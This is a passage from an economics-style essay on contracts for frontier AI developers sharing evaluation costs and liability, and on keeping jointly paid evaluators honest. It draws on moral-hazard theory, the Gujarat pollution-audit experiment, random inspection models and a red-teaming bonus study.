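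(e_A + e_B + e_C) − (e_A² + e_B² + e_C²)/2.

Each developer should therefore supply one unit, which gives a surplus of 1.5. But if they share the benefits equally, each gets a third of what its own effort produces. Developer i chooses eᵢ to maximise eᵢ/3 − eᵢ²/2, so it supplies only a third of a unit, and the surplus falls to 0.83. When n developers share equally, each supplies 1/n of the efficient effort, and ten developers would get less than a fifth of the possible surplus.

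Unequal shares would make this worse. If the developers' shares add up to 1, the surplus is 1 minus half the sum of the squared shares, so it is largest when the shares are equal.

No rule for sharing out the whole result can induce efficient effort. Holmstrom proved this, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a careful version of the proof. Suppose the result falls short of the efficient level by a small amount d. Since nobody knows who slacked, every developer has to lose about d to make slacking unattractive. With three developers, total pay then has to fall by about 3d. But if the developers always share out the whole result, their total pay falls by only d.

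An outside party can take the difference between the group's result and the developers' payments. In Border's version, each developer earns a fixed sum if the group reaches the efficient result and nothing otherwise. In the example, the outsider could pay each developer 0.8 if the total result is 3. Each developer then gains 0.3 after its cost of 0.5, and loses the whole payment if it slacks at all. The outsider keeps the remaining 0.6, or everything if the group misses the target. Economists say the outsider "breaks the budget".

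This contract has several weaknesses:

- If each developer expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is also its best response. One developer working alone would need to supply three units at a cost of 4.5.
- The outsider gains when the group fails. If C does no work, the result is 2 and the outsider keeps all of it instead of 0.6. It could pay C 1 to stay idle, and both would be better off.
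- Noise makes the target unfair. If the measured result has a normally distributed error with mean zero, the group would miss the target half the time even when everyone worked fully.

A smoother contract handles noise better. The outsider takes the whole result x and pays each developer x − 2. Each developer then earns the full value of its effort, and if the result is 3, the outsider pays out what it takes in. But each developer also bears all the noise. With a noise variance of 1 and their usual risk tolerances, this risk would cost A, B and C 3.5 in total, more than twice the surplus the contract is supposed to produce.

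*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) confirms that breaking the budget doesn't generally lead to fully efficient effort when the members are risk-averse. But risk aversion also makes possible what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all the members but one if the result is poor. The money stays in the group, but risk-averse members' fear of being punished can be enough to make everyone work. Among rules that share out the whole result, this one induces efficient effort in the widest range of cases. Few boards would sign such a contract, especially when bad luck could trigger it.

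The most practical fix is to get some information about who did what. *How to share it out* (2017) derives a rule that shares out the whole result and still induces efficient effort, by basing pay partly on an imperfect ranking of the partners' efforts. This doesn't contradict Holmstrom's theorem, which assumes that the partners see only their total result. A, B and C could each keep records of the tests they ran, and an independent reviewer could rank the records. The ranking would have to be hard to manipulate, since developers would otherwise compete to produce long records. If they can't agree on a measure, they need an outside party, preferably one that suffers when testing is poor. A government comes closer to this than a financial backer.

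### Losses bigger than a developer can pay

Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets could cause a loss of $100 billion, and a precaution would cut the chance of this from 2 percent to 1 percent. On average, the precaution saves society $1 billion but saves the developer only $100 million, because the developer can't lose more than it has. If the precaution costs $600 million, a developer that cares only about its own money won't take it. Lawyers call such a developer "judgment-proof" because it can't pay the full damages a court might award.

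Limited liability can also keep a company from paying its share of a loss under a joint contract. Under shares based on risk tolerance, C would owe a seventh of a $100 billion loss, or about $14 billion. If C had only $2 billion, A and B would have to cover the other $12 billion, or the victims would not be compensated for it. A company close to insolvency may also take gambles it would otherwise refuse, since its creditors bear most of the further losses. The CARA formulas don't account for either effect.

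Deposits and compulsory insurance can help with ordinary losses, but they can't cover a catastrophe, and its victims aren't parties to the contract. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a law for when an AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages. The other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Their shares would depend on how risky each was, judged by a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue from AI. Friedman bases the proposal on American guaranty associations, in which solvent insurers pay claims against insolvent ones.

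In the example, suppose two other developers have at least $45 billion each and would split the remaining $90 billion. The precaution then saves each of them $450 million on average. The three developers' savings add up to the full $1 billion, so together they have a reason to pay for a precaution costing $600 million. But the first developer still saves only $100 million. The scheme therefore works only if the other two can see what the first developer is doing and press or pay it to take more care, and if neither leaves this to the other.

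Friedman expects shared liability to encourage this kind of monitoring. He suggests that developers might agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for controlling AI systems, and insure one another, as many large American law firms do. Members would have a reason to share safety tools with rivals, because a rival's accident could cost them money. This would also weaken the pressure to cut corners to stay ahead.

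A developer might become careless if others will pay for its failures, so Friedman proposes that the others pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own resources. That company then loses as much as it would under current law. He acknowledges that bankrupting a developer could be harmful if it was well placed to prevent further accidents, or if less careful companies bought its assets. The others could instead start paying at a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's capacity. In that case the company might have to repay them over time, or lose access to government grants.

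He also concedes that the scheme depends on the underlying law. If courts rarely hold AI developers liable, there is little residual liability to share.

Other objections seem harder to answer. Computing power, model size and revenue measure a developer's scale better than its care, so a formula based on them would charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one of the same size. The industry may also be unable to pay after a disaster. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A shared cause of failure, such as a faulty evaluator, could also make several developers insolvent at once. Developers that pay for one another's failures would also share an interest in having courts and evaluators find fewer failures.

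Shared liability would still make developers care about a large loss that they now mostly ignore. It suits losses that are too large for one company to pay but that several could cover together, and it would work much better alongside independent evaluation than as a substitute for it.

### Rivalry and missing side payments

A bad result for one developer can benefit another. Suppose a public report of a flaw in A's model costs A 10 in sales, of which 6 go to B and 2 to C. As one agent, the three would lose only 2, so they would pay at most 2 to prevent its publication. A alone would pay up to 10 to prevent it, while B would pay up to 6 to have the report published.

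If B and C could hand their gains to A, all three would agree on what to do. But competition law makes it risky to compensate a rival for lost customers. Without such payments, B has a reason to test A's model harshly and leak what it finds, and A has a reason to keep B away from its systems.

A contract can reduce these conflicts without moving money between rivals. An independent evaluator could at first report each flaw only to the developer concerned, then tell the others what they need to know on a fixed date. This gives B fewer chances to profit from A's troubles, though the developers still can't be treated as one agent.

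Rivalry can make developers less averse to accidents that hurt everyone. Eliashberg and Winkler's utility functions can also represent a developer that dislikes seeing others do well. Suppose A and D each judge an outcome by their own gain minus half of the other's. If both lose 1, each counts this as a loss of only 0.5, because its rival lost too. If they can still make side payments, they continue to act as one agent, but their combined tolerance for a shared risk doubles from 2 to 4. A payer that ignored rivalry would overestimate how averse they are to an industry-wide accident.

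### Leaving after bad news

A risk-sharing agreement is useful only if members stay when they have to pay. Suppose A, B and C agree to share the legal costs of a joint evaluation in proportion to their risk tolerance. Early findings then show that A will face a lawsuit costing $70 million, of which B would owe $20 million and C $10 million. If B and C can leave freely, they will, and A will pay the whole sum. All three can foresee this when they sign, so an agreement with free exit gives them almost no protection against losses they learn about before payment is due.

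The contract can fix this by keeping developers liable for every evaluation that began before they left and requiring each to deposit the most it might owe. Large developers could easily afford the deposit, but a small one like C might not have the cash. The developers should also sign before testing starts, because one that already knows its result is clean won't want to insure the others.

Developers may be unable to agree on new terms when something unexpected happens. In *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States*, Echenique and Pourbabaee (2026) start with an efficient agreement to share a total that is the same in every possible future, then add a random shock to the total in each one. Members accept a new deal only if it makes everyone better off by some minimum amount, which might cover the cost of renegotiating. The probability that such a deal exists falls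 exponentially as the number of possible futures grows, whatever the members' attitudes to risk.

The result is strongest when there are very many possible futures. The paper's example has as many possible futures as there are securities on NASDAQ, and the probability is at most 0.67 percent. With 100 possible futures and the same other values, the limit rises to 88 percent, which is too high to be of much use to the developers. The theorem also concerns deals that help everyone, but a member who threatens to leave may extract a deal that helps only itself. A, B and C would still be wise to agree in advance on what happens after a serious finding.

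### A company may not act as one agent either

All these models treat each developer as a single decision-maker with one risk tolerance. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, show how a company's apparent attitude to risk depends on its rules for approving projects. If two managers each independently have a 50 percent chance of approving a project, the company will approve it 25 percent of the time when it requires both approvals and 75 percent of the time when it requires only one.

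The utility function that would explain the company's choices also depends on the approval rule. When approval has to be unanimous, this function is close to the lowest of the members' utilities at each point, so the company looks more risk-averse. When any one member can approve, it is close to the highest, so the company looks more willing to take risks. It is not the average of the members' utilities in either case.

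A developer may therefore not have a single risk tolerance for all its decisions. It might appear to tolerate more risk when a product team can launch a feature on its own authority than when a safety contract needs the consent of the lawyers, the finance department and the board. An estimate of τ based on its launches would then poorly predict which safety contracts it will sign.

Each company that joins also adds to the approvals a joint evaluation needs. If A, B and C each need two managers to agree, and each manager has an independent 50 percent chance of approving, a joint evaluation has less than a 2 percent chance of going ahead. The developers can avoid much of this problem by each appointing one representative who can approve tests and spend money up to an agreed limit. Each representative would still have to go back to their company's board about anything larger, including most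 of the delays and lawsuits for which risk attitudes matter most.

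## How can a jointly paid evaluator be kept honest?

Developers can agree with one another and still all want a misleading report. Suppose a joint evaluation finds a flaw that the systems of A, B and C share, and an honest report would force them to fix it before release, at a total cost of 10. Leaving the flaw in place would cause an expected harm of 30, of which the developers would bear 6 through lawsuits and lost customers and the public would bear 24. Fixing the flaw has a net value of 20 to society but leaves the developers 4 worse off, so they would pay up to 4 for a report that plays it down.

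A joint contract can increase the pressure on an evaluator to please its payers. When developers act as one, the group no longer includes rivals who might welcome bad news about a competitor. An evaluator that loses the common fund's business may also have no other customers, whereas it could replace one developer with another if they paid separately. Raising the pay slope doesn't help, because it strengthens the evaluator's incentive to deliver whatever the payers choose to reward.

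Other industries have long had this problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and looked away when signs of fraud appeared, according to Tech Policy Press. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

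### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on fixing the problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year for about a day, measures pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

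Many auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for false reports. But plants paid only about $480 for an audit (at the paper's rate of 50 rupees to the dollar), while measuring a typical textile plant properly would have cost about $800.

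The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900 per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. The researchers raised this money, so the plants did not pay into the pool.
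- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

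Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported only 7 percent of these plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59 percent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

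The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent and the average understatement of pollution by about 70 percent. Some cheating probably remained, since 39 percent of the new system's particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of its back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

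Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped.

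Nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. These plants had the most to fear from honest audits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit.

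### Which part did the work?

We can't tell from the experiment how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new system got random auditor assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Plants that can still choose their auditors can shop for a lenient one, even if a central pool pays the fee. A randomly assigned auditor can take the higher fee and still invent readings if nobody checks them. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

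The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, assuming nothing else changed for those plants at the same time.

The bonus can't be the whole explanation, though. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about $520 more than not doing them. The most accurate auditors earned only $350 more per audit than the least accurate, so an auditor who cared only about the bonus would still have skipped the work. Auditors also became more honest in the first year, before there was any bonus. They may have feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme, which would mean a modest check can be effective if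 it threatens future work.

*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four researchers' own network, reports that the regulator extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed charge. J-PAL says the regulator adopted the tested reforms but gives no details of back-checks or bonuses. It also doesn't report whether audits stayed accurate once industry took over the funding from the researchers, which is what A, B and C would most want to know.

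### What is different about AI

A second team can check a pollution reading by sampling the same chimney, but an AI evaluation often has no right answer that another team can find this way. If two teams disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, either may be wrong, and if they agree, both may have missed the same thing. Back-checks will therefore work best on claims a second team can reproduce, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it described or whether a safeguard stops a particular attack, and less well on broad judgements about a model's character.

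Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 42 audit firms working in the two regions in the first year and more wanting to join the new system than it needed. But if only two organisations can test a model for help with biological weapons, choosing between them at random adds little independence. The fund could still choose at random which findings to re-check. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an embedded evaluator clearly does.

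An evaluator who works in a developer's office for months might come to see things the developer's way without any corrupt motive. Duflo and colleagues mention work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat experiment didn't test the risk of long assignments, since its auditors spent about three days a year at each plant.

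The regulator's power also matters. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator read the reports and could shut the plants down. If the only reader of an adverse AI report is the developer it criticises, better incentives for the evaluator may make the report more honest but change little else. Even in Gujarat, around 30 percent of eligible plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. A voluntary AI fund could similarly miss the developers it most needs to include.

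### Random inspection

In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, Fallah and Jordan (2023) work out when a payer needs back-checks at all. In their model, a company can skip a safety step without the payer seeing. Skipping it saves the company k but causes serious harm with probability p. An inspector visits with probability q and can tell for certain whether the company took the step. The company loses its expected payment T if harm occurs or if the inspector finds that it skipped the step.

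A company that takes the step ends up with T − k. One that skips it keeps its pay only if it avoids both the harm and the inspector, so it expects (1 − p)·(1 − q)·T. It will take the step if

T·(1 − (1 − p)·(1 − q)) ≥ k.

Without inspections, q is zero and the condition becomes T·p ≥ k, so the threat of losing pay has less effect the rarer the harm is. The payer won't pay more than R, the highest expected value of the work, so no linear contract can make the company take the step when p is below k/R.

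The same reasoning applies to an evaluator that can skip a thorough search. Suppose the search costs it 1, its work is worth at most 20, and skipping the search leads to harm 1 percent of the time. Without inspections, the evaluator would need a payment of 100 to make searching worthwhile. Inspecting about 9 percent of jobs is enough if the payment is 10, and about 19 percent if it is 5. In this example, the developers can inspect less often if they pay more.

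Fallah and Jordan show that when inspections become more expensive, the payer should inspect less and pay more. When the safety step becomes more expensive, the payer should also pay more, but the best inspection rate can rise or fall because the higher pay already gives the company more to lose.

A payer with a limited budget for inspecting several companies may do best to ignore many that are expensive to inspect. This rewards companies for making inspection difficult. In a joint AI contract, a developer whose security rules make checking difficult could likewise end up with the fewest checks on the evaluator's work on its systems. If each developer paid the extra cost of checks on its own systems, it would have less to gain from obstructing them.

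### Paying for a second opinion

Inspection in that model reveals whether the agent took care, but usually a payer can only buy more evidence about the result. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study contracts that say in advance which first results will trigger a second opinion and how pay will depend on it. They show that finding the best such contract is computationally hard in general, but manageable if the agent has only a few possible actions. It is also manageable if the second opinion is an independent draw from the same distribution as the first and better results are always stronger evidence of effort.

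They also give an example in which paying for a second opinion cancels the gain from the work. Good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the payer. The first report looks the same whether the work was good or bad, and a second opinion that reveals which it was costs 1. The payer has to spend 2 in total on the agent and the check, so it gains nothing, even though good work would create a surplus of 1 if both sides could trust each other.

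The payer can lower the expected cost of checking by checking at random. If it checks 10 percent of the time and pays 10 when the checked work is good, the agent still expects to earn 1, but the expected cost of checking falls to 0.1. Checking 1 percent of the time and paying 100 is cheaper still. The payer can always do slightly better by checking less and promising more, so no best contract exists. In practice, an evaluator would doubt that it would ever be paid 100, and a risk-averse one would want extra pay for taking that risk.

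Garbuz and colleagues prove that a best contract exists again if checked work can never earn more than unchecked work. But in their example, this cap also removes the benefit of random checks. If the payer checks half the time, it must pay 2 for every report that passes or goes unchecked, because a lazy agent escapes detection half the time. It then spends 2.5 on work worth 2. Random checks would be more useful if the evaluator expected later contracts, since getting caught cutting corners would lose it future fees as well as this one. That seems to be part of what happened in Gujarat.

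Developers can also save money by spending most of their budget for second opinions on reports that list no flaws, because they can usually reproduce a reported flaw themselves.

### Penalties for missed failures

A contract could instead make the evaluator pay when a flaw it missed causes harm, but for rare catastrophes the penalty would have to be impractically large. Suppose an evaluator that skips part of its work saves $500,000 but faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that investigators trace back to it. If careful work would prevent all such accidents, the penalty would have to be at least $500 million to make skipping unattractive. If careful work would prevent only half of them, the penalty would have to be at least $1 billion, and a careful evaluator would sometimes have to pay it too.

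No evaluation nonprofit could pay such a sum, so it would be as judgment-proof as a developer that causes a catastrophe. Evaluators that took the threat seriously might refuse the riskiest jobs. If back-checks cover 20 percent of jobs and reliably detect skipped work, a penalty of only $2.5 million is enough. The contract should therefore rely mainly on penalties for failing to do promised work, which a back-check can establish soon afterwards, and much less on penalties that follow a disaster.

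### Bonuses for accuracy

The Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for accurate reports, whether a plant was clean or dirty. Unlike pay per flaw, such a bonus also rewards an honest all-clear. But it is a weak incentive when flaws are rare, because an evaluator that always reports an all-clear will usually be right.

Suppose testing costs the evaluator 1 and finds every flaw. A second team re-checks 20 percent of jobs, and the evaluator earns a bonus if the second team agrees with it. If 20 percent of systems have a serious flaw, a lazy evaluator that always reports an all-clear loses the bonus on 4 percent of jobs, so the bonus must be at least 25 to make testing worthwhile. If only 2 percent of systems have a serious flaw, the bonus must be at least 250.

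Planting flaws can avoid this problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract by Rahman (2012) in which the payer randomly changes something and sees whether the agent reports the change. A developer could hide a known weakness in some of the systems it gives the evaluator. If it does this in 20 percent of jobs, a bonus of 5 for reporting the planted flaws is enough, however rare real flaws are. The developer already knows the answer, so no second team is needed. But the planted flaws have to be hard to recognise as plants. They also only show whether the evaluator can find the kinds of flaw somebody thought to plant. An independent administrator should choose them, since developers who want an all-clear might plant only easy ones.

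### Paying red-teamers for new failures

Developers who share an evaluator also don't want to pay for the same discovery repeatedly. In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tested whether a bonus for novelty helps in red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two online experiments, recruiting 521 and 554 people respectively. Each participant had three chats with a small model from the company Mistral and tried to make it produce harassing messages.

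Software scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harassment. It also scored novelty by measuring how far a message's meaning was from that of the closest earlier message. The control group's bonus depended only on harassment. The other group saw the novelty scores, which multiplied its bonus. In the first experiment, the multiplier ran from 0 to 1, so this group could earn no more than the control group for the same harassment score. In the second, it ran from 1 to 2, so the group earned at least as much.

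The researchers expected the novelty bonus to improve results, which they measured mainly by multiplying harassment by novelty for the best reply in each chat. Instead, the group paid for novelty did worse in both experiments (p = 0.025 and 0.037 in tests for the opposite of the predicted effect). Its best replies were only marginally more novel, and it was significantly worse at getting the model to harass anyone. Participants apparently found it hard to pursue both goals at once.

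In the first experiment, where the formula held down the novelty group's pay, that group delivered more per pound of bonus than the control group. In the second, it delivered less per pound, and average pay across all participants rose from £6.41 to £9.79 an hour. The groups sent similar numbers of messages in both experiments, so the extra pay doesn't seem to have increased effort.

When Rehse and colleagues looked only at replies above a minimum level of harassment, the novelty group's replies were consistently more novel, and at some cut-offs the group also did better on the combined measure. A contract could therefore count novelty towards the bonus only for flaws that reach a set level of severity. These results are tentative because the paper is an unfinished draft, which elsewhere gives the number of participants as "over 200", and because the participants were ordinary internet users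 attacking an old model. Professional evaluators may be better at pursuing two goals. Still, the experiments are a reason for developers to test a complicated bonus on a small scale first.

In a joint contract, a bonus that rewarded only new flaws would discourage the evaluator from checking whether a flaw found in A's model also exists in the models of B and C. That check is valuable even though the flaw is no longer new.

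### Bodies that industries have paid for

Industries have long paid for bodies that inspect them. In 1865 a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person and injured several others. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, according to Tech Policy Press. It became the first TÜV, one of a family of German inspection organisations. An association that insures the boilers it inspects pays for some of the faults it misses, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. This works when the association can afford the losses, as it could for most boiler explosions.

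The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Nuclear utilities pay its dues, and their executives sit on its board. INPO inspects and grades their plants but keeps its reports confidential. A bad grade still costs a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. American reactors have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since the early 1980s. It's hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because a government regulator could also close unsafe plants. INPO's inspections didn't prevent the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid.

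The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980 to study air pollution, gets roughly half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. One committee chooses the studies, and a separate committee that had no part in choosing them reviews the results. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two influential studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry critics had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed their findings.

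INPO's members all prefer good grades, so its independence depends on the insurer, the regulator and the fear that another utility's accident will damage the whole industry. The Health Effects Institute's payers have conflicting interests, and neither can easily get a convenient answer by threatening to withdraw. An AI fund could imitate this by having a government pay half. In the example at the start of this section, a government that cared about the public's loss of 24 would have a strong reason to resist the developers' wish to play down the flaw.

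### Do the proposals for AI meet the test?

The assessment fund proposed in Tech Policy Press would charge each large developer 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be $10 million to $50 million for each top company. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors. It would also set standards for who qualifies, rotate assessors after a fixed period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

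*Frontier AI Auditing* puts more weight on how deeply auditors can investigate, and defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and says the top two aren't yet feasible. Audit findings would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to the model.

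| | Gujarat experiment | Assessment fund | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | A random draw | The fund | Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a flat rate | The fund, from developers' dues | Calls for alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineering colleges, by repeating 20 percent of readings | Accreditation bodies, by certifying assessors | A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation |

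The fund would separate assessors from individual developers, but it has no equivalent of the back-checks or the accuracy bonus. Gujarat's old system had certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, and its auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings. Accreditation and rotation are therefore unlikely to keep assessors honest unless somebody also repeats part of their work. The auditor of auditors would be well suited to this, but it would need its own staff, access to developers' systems, and a budget that developers couldn't cut in response to unfavourable findings.

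*Capture* remains possible even if the fund's administrator is independent. After an embarrassing report, developers could ask for a friendlier administrator, reduce their contributions, or leave. Multi-year commitments and a board on which developers hold a minority of seats would make this harder, as would a rule that the administrator alone decides whether to rehire an evaluator. Back-checkers also need oversight, because they could start colluding with auditors over time, as Duflo and colleagues warn. That seems more likely in a field where most of the specialists know one another.

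Access is probably the biggest practical obstacle to a back-check. The developer has to admit a second team on the same terms as the first. Because the system may have changed since the first test, the developer would also have to preserve the version used in it, along with its settings and records. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality terms. That might satisfy a developer's security staff, but it would leave fewer people able to notice a mistake.

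Cost is a weaker objection. Fully repeating one evaluation in five would add about 20 percent to the bill, and repeating only selected findings would add less. In Gujarat, the researchers put the total cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. But simply inspecting more companies may be poor value. In a separate study of extra government inspections by the same team, described in a grant summary on Grantome, inspectors had to visit and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up. An AI fund with a limited budget should probably keep some checks random, so that every evaluator expects them, and use the rest to recheck evaluations that found no problems in the systems that could do the most harm.

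Charging dues on capital spending could also make two equally risky developers pay very different amounts, because a developer that owns its data centres has far more capital spending than one that rents the same computing power. Dues based on total spending on computing, whether owned or rented, would be fairer and almost as easy to audit.
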